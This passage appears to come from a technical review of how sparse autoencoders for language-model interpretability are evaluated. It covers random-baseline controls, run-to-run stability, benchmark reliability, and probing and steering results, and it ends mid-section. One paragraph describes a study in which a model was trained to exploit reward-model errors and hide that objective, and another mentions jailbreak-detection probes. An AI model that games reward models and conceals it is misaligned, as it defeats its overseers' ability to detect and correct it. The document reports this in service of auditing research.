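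Suppose 100 people take 20 unrelated tests. With unlimited people, every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would be 1. With 100, chance correlations push the largest to nearly 2, and eight or nine of the 20 exceed 1. Tom Swift's rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would count all of those as factors, though the data are noise. A stricter version of Horn's method keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in 95% of random data sets, so it would keep nothing here about 19 times out of 20. A factor that passes is stronger than noise, but it may still be a mixture of the real factors.

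For comparing factors from two studies, Ledyard Tucker introduced the congruence coefficient in 1951. For two columns of loadings $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ it is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \lambda'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \,\sum_i \lambda_i'^2}}$$

The congruence coefficient is the same cosine similarity that SAE researchers use to compare directions. Psychometricians usually want at least 0.95 before they treat two factors as equal. They need a high cutoff because loadings that are all positive can give a high coefficient even when their patterns differ. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on three tests have a congruence of 0.86 with the same loadings in reverse order.

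Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. SAE researchers can therefore use a lower cutoff, often 0.7, but this still allows angles of up to 46 degrees. If one run learns a true feature and another learns an equal mixture of that feature and a perpendicular one, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and count as a match.

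### SAEs with random parts

Besides their synthetic tests, Korznikov and colleagues built controls for real activations by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They used three versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
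- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table gives average results over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well one or five latents can predict a labelled concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city, without altering other facts about it.

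| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The directions in the table's frozen decoder are spread to imitate real activations. When they were instead sampled uniformly from all possible directions, the decoder's explained variance fell to 0.430, but its other scores changed by less than 0.03.

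Korznikov and colleagues also measured automated interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each latent from inputs on which it fired, and a second copy of the model used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on new inputs. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

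The paper's main claim is that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the scores it cites come from different baselines, and no single one matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, but did badly on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, but did worse on probing.

### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

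The soft-frozen decoder came closest on explained variance, interpretability and RAVEL, but it is not a purely random control. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $t$ a direction that training would like it to have. In 2,304 dimensions the two are almost perpendicular. The latent can then move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This direction has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the start, as the constraint requires, and 0.6 with the target. Chance alone would give a similarity of about 0.02 with the target. The latent can get slightly closer, to about 0.67, if it begins at whichever of the 73,728 starting directions is closest to the target, which typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it.

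Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any latent is less than $10^{-315}$. This calculation concerns latents that point exactly at the feature and does not rule out partial alignment. When many latents are added together, their random parts mostly cancel, while their learned parts can reinforce one another.

The paper's experiment with tighter limits shows how much small movements help. A decoder direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a target perpendicular to that starting direction. Yet this version explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.681 on RAVEL, compared with 43% and 0.562 for evenly chosen directions that could not move. Most of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage over the frozen one therefore comes from learning within the constraint.

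The result still counts against RAVEL as a test of directions, because latents that had to stay at least about 50 degrees from most targets scored as well as latents that could point anywhere. It provides little evidence about whether an SAE needs to learn.

### What the fully frozen versions show

Probing and automated interpretability depend on when a latent fires. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this through its encoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two tests. Its single-latent probing score of 0.638 is about 62% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score, even though random weights determine what each latent responds to. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to dictionary size, because almost any concept will match a few of tens of thousands of random patterns. The trained SAE's much higher interpretability scores show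 that training changes what a typical latent responds to.

The RAVEL score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores only slightly higher, at 0.554, while the trained SAE scores 0.720. Random directions are therefore a poor basis for editing at this layer.

RAVEL scores vary little on the other two layers in the study. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one version of the frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. Close scores on these layers are weak evidence that random directions work, because the test barely separates a trained SAE from a useless one.

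The trained SAEs had a clearer lead on probing. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 with one latent, compared with 0.730 for the version with a frozen decoder and 0.722 for the one with a frozen encoder. On Llama, the trained SAE scored 0.766 and the two frozen versions scored 0.69–0.71. Across all models and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

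SAEs learn something that the random baselines lack, but a probing score of 0.70 is not evidence of this, because a random dictionary can reach that score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing their scores on each metric separately.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. If a high score meant that an SAE had captured what a model learned in training, SAEs trained on the random copies should score much lower.

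In many settings, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time. Interpretability then fell close to chance, so the test could at least detect a complete lack of structure.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds a set of directions and $z$ is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

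$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random linear map changes the directions of the features in its input but not their sparse strengths. An SAE can therefore find easily described latents for particular words in a network that has learned nothing about language. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can still preserve sparse structure, and may even add to it.

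They also found that the trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things.

Earlier studies had found larger differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues' results partly agree, because small random models scored relatively poorly, though the gap narrowed with size. Karvonen and colleagues, working on board games, also found that SAEs did much better on trained networks. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual because its meaningful units are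 sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

Another possible reading is that the SAEs described both models accurately, since a random network also carries each token's identity forward and the SAE found that information. Heap and colleagues allow for this reading and do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. Their result undermines the inference that an SAE with a high average interpretability score has found a learned computation.

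### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

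Two training runs shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of one run's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. The shared fraction fell as the dictionary or L0 grew, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs shared more latents than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared.

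The latents that did not reappear in the other run were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire, with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run fired on fragments inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some recognisable patterns that another run finds.

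Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 96 runs to estimate how often each latent returns. Their TopK SAEs had 16,384 latents and read the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match above 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs, but few were near that average, since many returned in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two results don't conflict, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and the match here uses decoder directions alone.

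The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tracked surface details more often, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents damaged explained variance and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents because they fired less often.

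### Good scores without the same latents

An SAE's scores can come close to their final values long before its latents stop changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million. Several other benchmark scores did not improve steadily with more data.

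Agreement with the reference improved steadily with training. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. At 5 million tokens, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, so most had a recognisable counterpart long before their directions were close.

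Even these low figures may make the SAEs look more consistent across runs than they are. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs. Each SAE has at least 16,384 latents, so this would almost never happen by chance. The runs probably started from the same random weights.

A shared start matters because directions can stay close to it. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, the directions in a JumpReLU SAE still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. At that similarity, two latents that share a start but learn perpendicular targets have a cosine similarity of 0.64 with each other, while two that learn the same target from different starts have a similarity of only 0.36. A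 shared start can therefore make different latents look alike, and runs with separate starts can look different even when they have learned the same thing.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had the same random seed. The shared seed probably helped an earlier study match latents across Gemma's layers.

### Attempts to make runs agree

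Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. They propose measuring it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, which applies the MCC to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned one and a true one. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language model activations. On synthetic data, they found that the measure reliably indicated recovery of the true features.

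The average of 0.80 can't be compared directly with the 30% or 42% of latents shared, because it comes from a different measure, which ignores when latents fire. Nelson and colleagues checked both this measure and when latents fire. They made three cumulative changes to the TopK SAE: allowing negative strengths, penalising overlap between directions, and refining the code in five steps. They call the last two versions identifiable SAEs. The table gives their results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. Overlap in the table is the number of latents that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in either.

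| Version | Squared error | Average similarity of directions | Overlap in firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For TopK, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input also fire in the other run. Of the four SAEs, the one with the lowest reconstruction error agreed least between runs, both in its latents' directions and in which latents fired. The one that agreed most reconstructed worse than plain TopK.

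Wang and colleagues developed an ordered SAE, which is meant to put the most common features first in its sequence of latents. They compared two training runs by the average similarity of matched directions and by how closely the order of matched latents agreed, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE scored almost 0.8 for order, and its early latents were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka SAEs. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of its 4,096 latents, and over the whole dictionary its directions agreed less between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs.

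Wang and colleagues also trained two ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same initial weights, but with different collections of text. The two SAEs' latents came out in nearly the same order and had an average similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the later latents had barely changed during training.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement, because an SAE that gives a different answer each time cannot reliably give the true one. But agreement does not prove that the answer is true, because where the objective favours absorption, better training would bring every run to the same wrong answer. Some rotation criteria similarly gave the same wrong solution for Thurstone's boxes from every start.

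In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true features. If each run's errors were independent, two runs would resemble each other less than they resemble the true features, so the runs probably shared some errors. The ordered SAEs had a similarity of 0.81 with the true features and 0.66 with one another, which is about 0.81 squared, as independent errors would produce. Song and colleagues' proxy should therefore work where the objective favours the true features, but agreement between runs cannot show whether the objective favours them.

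When two training runs produce different dictionaries, at most one can be right if each is supposed to be a complete list, as Nelson and colleagues argue. But if the network has far more features than the SAE has latents, each run could find a different selection of real features. Many unshared latents are rare, which fits this explanation.

A third possibility is that the network uses a plane or larger subspace without preferred axes, as with GPT-2's circle for the days of the week. Different runs could then describe the same subspace with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this: unstable latents from different runs covered much the same subspace, even though the individual directions did not match. But that subspace had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. In a synthetic model whose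 true features were confined to a small subspace, their SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

On this view, *Understanding AI from the Inside* rightly advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. But "valid" here means the decompositions reconstruct the activations equally well. The network might compute with the variables in only one of them, or in none.

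Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that SAE latents are the canonical units that Leask and colleagues looked for. An "Einstein" latent, for example, could appear in every run and still break down into simpler latents. Changing the dictionary size could also replace latents that every run at the original size had found.

Agreement between runs also needs a random control. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder have identical directions although neither has learned any, and SAEs trained on a random language model might agree simply because they find the same words. To apply Cattell's comparison with unstructured data to SAEs, one would train several on the real model and several on a randomised copy, all from different starting weights, and compare how well the SAEs within each group agree on feature directions and on when features fire.

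## What success or failure on downstream tasks shows

Researchers also judge SAEs by how well they work on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in a text or changing what a model writes. A high score shows that the SAE is useful for that task, but it is evidence of a faithful decomposition only if an unfaithful one would probably have scored lower.

Suppose 90% of faithful decompositions would pass a downstream test, but so would 80% of unfaithful ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a decomposition is faithful by only 90/80, or about 1.1, and a failure halves them. If just 10% of unfaithful decompositions would pass, a pass multiplies the odds by nine and a failure divides them by nine.

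*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting whether a passage expresses a given concept, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SAE latents chosen by their descriptions scored 0.695. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared in the passage scored 0.914, although it never used the network's activations and so could not describe the network's variables.

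### Criterion and construct validity

Psychologists distinguish criterion validity from construct validity. An entrance exam has criterion validity if its scores predict later grades, which is enough for a school that uses it for that purpose. A claim that a questionnaire measures anxiety requires construct validity, because no single outcome defines anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that researchers should state how the attribute relates to other things, derive predictions and test many of them. If a prediction fails, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, but the theory may also be wrong or the experiment badly designed.

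The claim that an SAE helps detect harmful requests needs only criterion validity, while the claim that its latents are the network's variables needs construct validity. Failure on a downstream task does not disprove the second claim. The latents may be wrong, but the researcher may also have picked the wrong ones, or even the right features may not help with the task.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) added a way to check the measurements themselves by measuring several traits with several methods. Suppose pupils rate their own sociability and honesty, and their classmates rate them too. The two ratings of sociability should agree well. If self-rated sociability agrees better with self-rated honesty than with classmates' ratings of sociability, the self-ratings may mostly measure how favourably pupils describe themselves.

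### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues built to compare SAEs on more than reconstruction, has eight measures:

| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts the next token |
| Automated interpretability | Checks whether a description of a latent predicts when it fires |
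| Sparse probing | Predicts a labelled concept from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | Looks for words on which a first-letter latent is silent and another latent carries the letter's direction |
| Unlearning | Pushes biology-related latents to negative values and checks that the model loses dangerous biology knowledge but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroes the latents for an unwanted cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves |
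| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact about something and checks that other facts stay the same |

To measure spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier on texts about male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender as well as profession. They then zero the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on texts with every combination of gender and profession. If zeroing the latents raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 0.95, the score is (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.4.

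Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. The Matryoshka SAE had weaker reconstruction but led on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, most clearly with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40–200. Above an L0 of 200 it often did not lead, and its advantage on SCR did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

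Reconstruction and task scores diverged in other ways too. The ReLU SAE had the worst reconstruction, but at an L0 above 200 it was the best at predicting a concept from a single latent. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every type of SAE but worsened absorption and SCR for most types.

Task scores can mislead as well. In the first version of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other types. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the original ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents never fired.

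### How reliable the measures are

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures in 2026 and recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores when ten latents were zeroed. With 500 zeroed, the correlation between SCR and true recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP had almost no correlation with recovery when ten latents were zeroed. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the test zeroed 500 latents, which would imply that training made the SAE worse.

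Two of the Matryoshka SAE's five wins are therefore weak evidence. The other three still count, as does its good recovery in most of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests.

The audit also includes a check similar to Campbell and Fiske's, of whether different measures agree. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was 0.08. On several measures, a different one of the four ranked first in each of three training runs. SAEBench can therefore help researchers choose between types of SAE, but it is a poor guide to small changes in their settings. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

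### What automated interpretability can miss

In SAEBench's version of automated interpretability scoring, the language model tests its description of a latent, such as "mentions of Asian countries", on a mix of texts that activate the latent and randomly chosen texts.

Checking a latent's description against random texts is a good test of whether the description fits typical cases, but it can easily miss absorption. Suppose the latent for Asian countries never fires on "India". A random text can reveal the gap only if it mentions India. If one text in 500 does, a test with ten random texts has about a 2% chance of including such a text.

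A description can also be too broad in a way that the test texts do not reveal. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all.

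Descriptions can also make a latent look worse than it is. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was about researchers' names.

Even a perfect description of a latent covers only when it fires, and the network may not use that latent. The score also evaluates each latent separately, so a dictionary with one latent for every common word could score very well while missing all the variables that are more abstract. This may be why SAEs trained on random networks can do well on this test. Chanin could not compare these scores with true recovery because the artificial activations have no text to describe.

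### Probing against simple classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on an SAE's latents than on the original activations. They reasoned that if latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. Their 113 datasets included tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

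For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including ordinary logistic regression. Most comparisons simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. They measured the value of SAEs by how much this practitioner's results improved when SAEs were among the available methods.

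On Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two examples, or when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. They also did worse on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

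One apparent success for SAE probes shrank when they were compared with a stronger baseline. The original SAE probes used only the activation at the last token and beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still limited to the last token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added a standard method that could also draw on the whole text, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

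Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect. Probes on a few SAE latents did worse, although the team had expected them to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

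These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs for probing, but weaker evidence that their latents are wrong. A linear probe can learn any direction in the activations, so with plenty of labelled examples it may not need a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might help only a little. The results with few examples are more worrying, because a handful of examples might be enough to pick out a latent that matched the concept exactly. But many of the tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, probably do not correspond to a single feature.

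Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs also scored close to trained ones on some probing tests. A probing score, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether an SAE's decomposition is faithful.

### Steering in AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, usually by adding a direction, so that its text moves towards a concept. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the published descriptions of SAE latents. They steered the models towards each concept as they answered ordinary instructions. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

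$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent answer that follows the instruction but ignores the concept therefore scores zero. The table shows averages over the four layers, along with scores for detecting the same concepts:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
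| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It is one of the simplest directions to compute, but it beat the SAE on both tasks. Prompting's lead is less informative about SAEs, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

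Much of the SAE's deficit in detection came from its latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples to choose each latent, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. A direction that reveals a concept in the activations may therefore not make the model write about it.

### Choosing latents by their effects

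In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the poor results came partly from choosing the wrong latents. They multiply a latent's direction by the model's output weights to find the words it should promote. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt and give it a high output score if those words become likely.

One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent in a later layer promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

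On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 on one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 on the other. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on those layers in AxBench. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against AxBench's SAE scores. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gains were 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because filtering drops the concepts whose latents have little effect, while LoRA's average includes all 500 concepts.

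Better descriptions of latents also help SAE steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several Stack Exchange forums, steering came close to the score AxBench reported for LoRA. However, they did not run LoRA on the new concepts, which may have been easier than AxBench's, since prompting also scored higher on them. Selecting latents by output score improved steering only a little, and prompting still worked better than SAE steering.

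The most direct study of whether interpretable latents are useful for steering is by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its AxBench steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest at an L0 of about 50 and was not statistically significant at an L0 of 80 or above.

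Even this modest relationship may not show that clearer latents steer better. The steering test uses the latent's description as its target, so a wrong description lowers both scores.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its most likely next words. In their results, this raised steering scores by about 30% on average over selection by output score, although the paper's headline figure is 52.52%. An SAE's gain from selection had almost no correlation with its interpretability. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears, but the correlation concerns only the size of the gain, so a more interpretable SAE could still score higher after selection.

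Other work also treats the choice of latents as the main problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best strategy, and that adding related latents can help when an SAE has split a concept. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely other latents' directions surround a latent's own partly predicts how much steering that latent needs, though the prediction is weaker in deeper layers.

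SAE steering is therefore more useful than AxBench suggested, at least for selected concepts. But a high output score is limited evidence of faithfulness, because one could use the model's output weights alone to build a direction that promotes "hair", without learning anything about the features at that layer.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Detection and steering both start with a concept that the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts the researcher has not named. For example, a medical researcher might use an SAE to find unexpected topics in patients' notes that predict a health outcome. The negative results on probing and steering do not count against this use, because researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't yet identified.

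Discoveries of this kind are also easier to check than latents. Once a researcher has used an SAE to find a topic, they can define it in ordinary words and test the prediction on new notes. The idea can hold up even if the latent that led to it is incomplete or mixed, so a successful discovery is good evidence that the SAE is useful but weak evidence that it is faithful.

Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods than SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were probably mislabeled. They used another to find that the AI text in a dataset for telling AI text from human text was more likely to end in a full stop. They also found both problems with ordinary logistic regression. An SAE still has the advantage of giving researchers many separate leads instead of the one they get from a single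 classifier.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more realistic test. Researchers trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this behavior. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

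This shows that SAEs can contribute to a realistic investigation, but not how much they contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. In a fairer test, several teams would get the same weights and data, but only some would get an SAE.

### Reading proxy and task scores together

The usual proxy scores, reconstruction and L0, can agree or disagree with a task score in four ways:

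| Proxy scores | Task score | Likely explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The SAE keeps information that the task needs, in a usable form | Compare it with a frozen SAE and a simple classifier |
| Good | Poor | The latents mix features, the researcher chose the wrong ones, or the task does not need them | Choose latents by their effects, then try a task where the right features should help |
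| Poor | Good | The SAE captures what this task needs and misses other things, or the task is easy | Test other concepts and look at what the reconstruction leaves out |
| Poor | Poor | The SAE has too little training or unsuitable settings, or the method does not work | Retrain it before drawing conclusions about the method |

When the scores disagree, it helps to know how a correct decomposition would score. Researchers can estimate this by running the test on artificial data with a perfect SAE, as Chanin did. The perfect SAE did worse on SCR than many flawed ones, so a low SCR score is little reason to reject an SAE.

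Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an SAE only needs to be useful. Kantamneni and Engels see progress on practical applications as the main way forward. This view has a lot in its favour, because researchers can measure usefulness without knowing the true features, and an SAE is unlikely to do well against strong baselines by accident. For someone who wants to filter harmful requests, the filter that works best is the right choice, even if its parts match nothing in the network.

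But usefulness is enough only when one can test the SAE in the conditions where it will be used. The living-room latent was an excellent detector on English text but not on French text. If an auditor concludes that a model has no hidden objective because no latent indicates one, the auditor has no such test and is relying on the dictionary to include every variable that matters.

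## Whether the network uses the features: causal interventions

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to judge a questionnaire by testing many predictions about what it measures. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter rule. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary fairly well, because both increase with age. But it does not measure vocabulary, because teaching a child new words does not change the child's shoe size.

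Under this rule, an SAE latent must meet two conditions. The network must use the variable that the latent supposedly represents, and changing that variable must change the latent's firing. An SAE fitted to activations can fail either condition and still describe the data well. Researchers can test the first condition by changing activations along the latent's direction and observing the network's output, and the second by changing the input and observing the latent.

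*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* adds that a model of differences between people does not support causal claims about any one person. A general factor may explain why some pupils score higher than others without describing how any pupil solves a problem. An SAE likewise summarises differences across millions of inputs, so finding out whether the network uses a latent's direction on a particular input requires an experiment on that input.

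### Editing a latent

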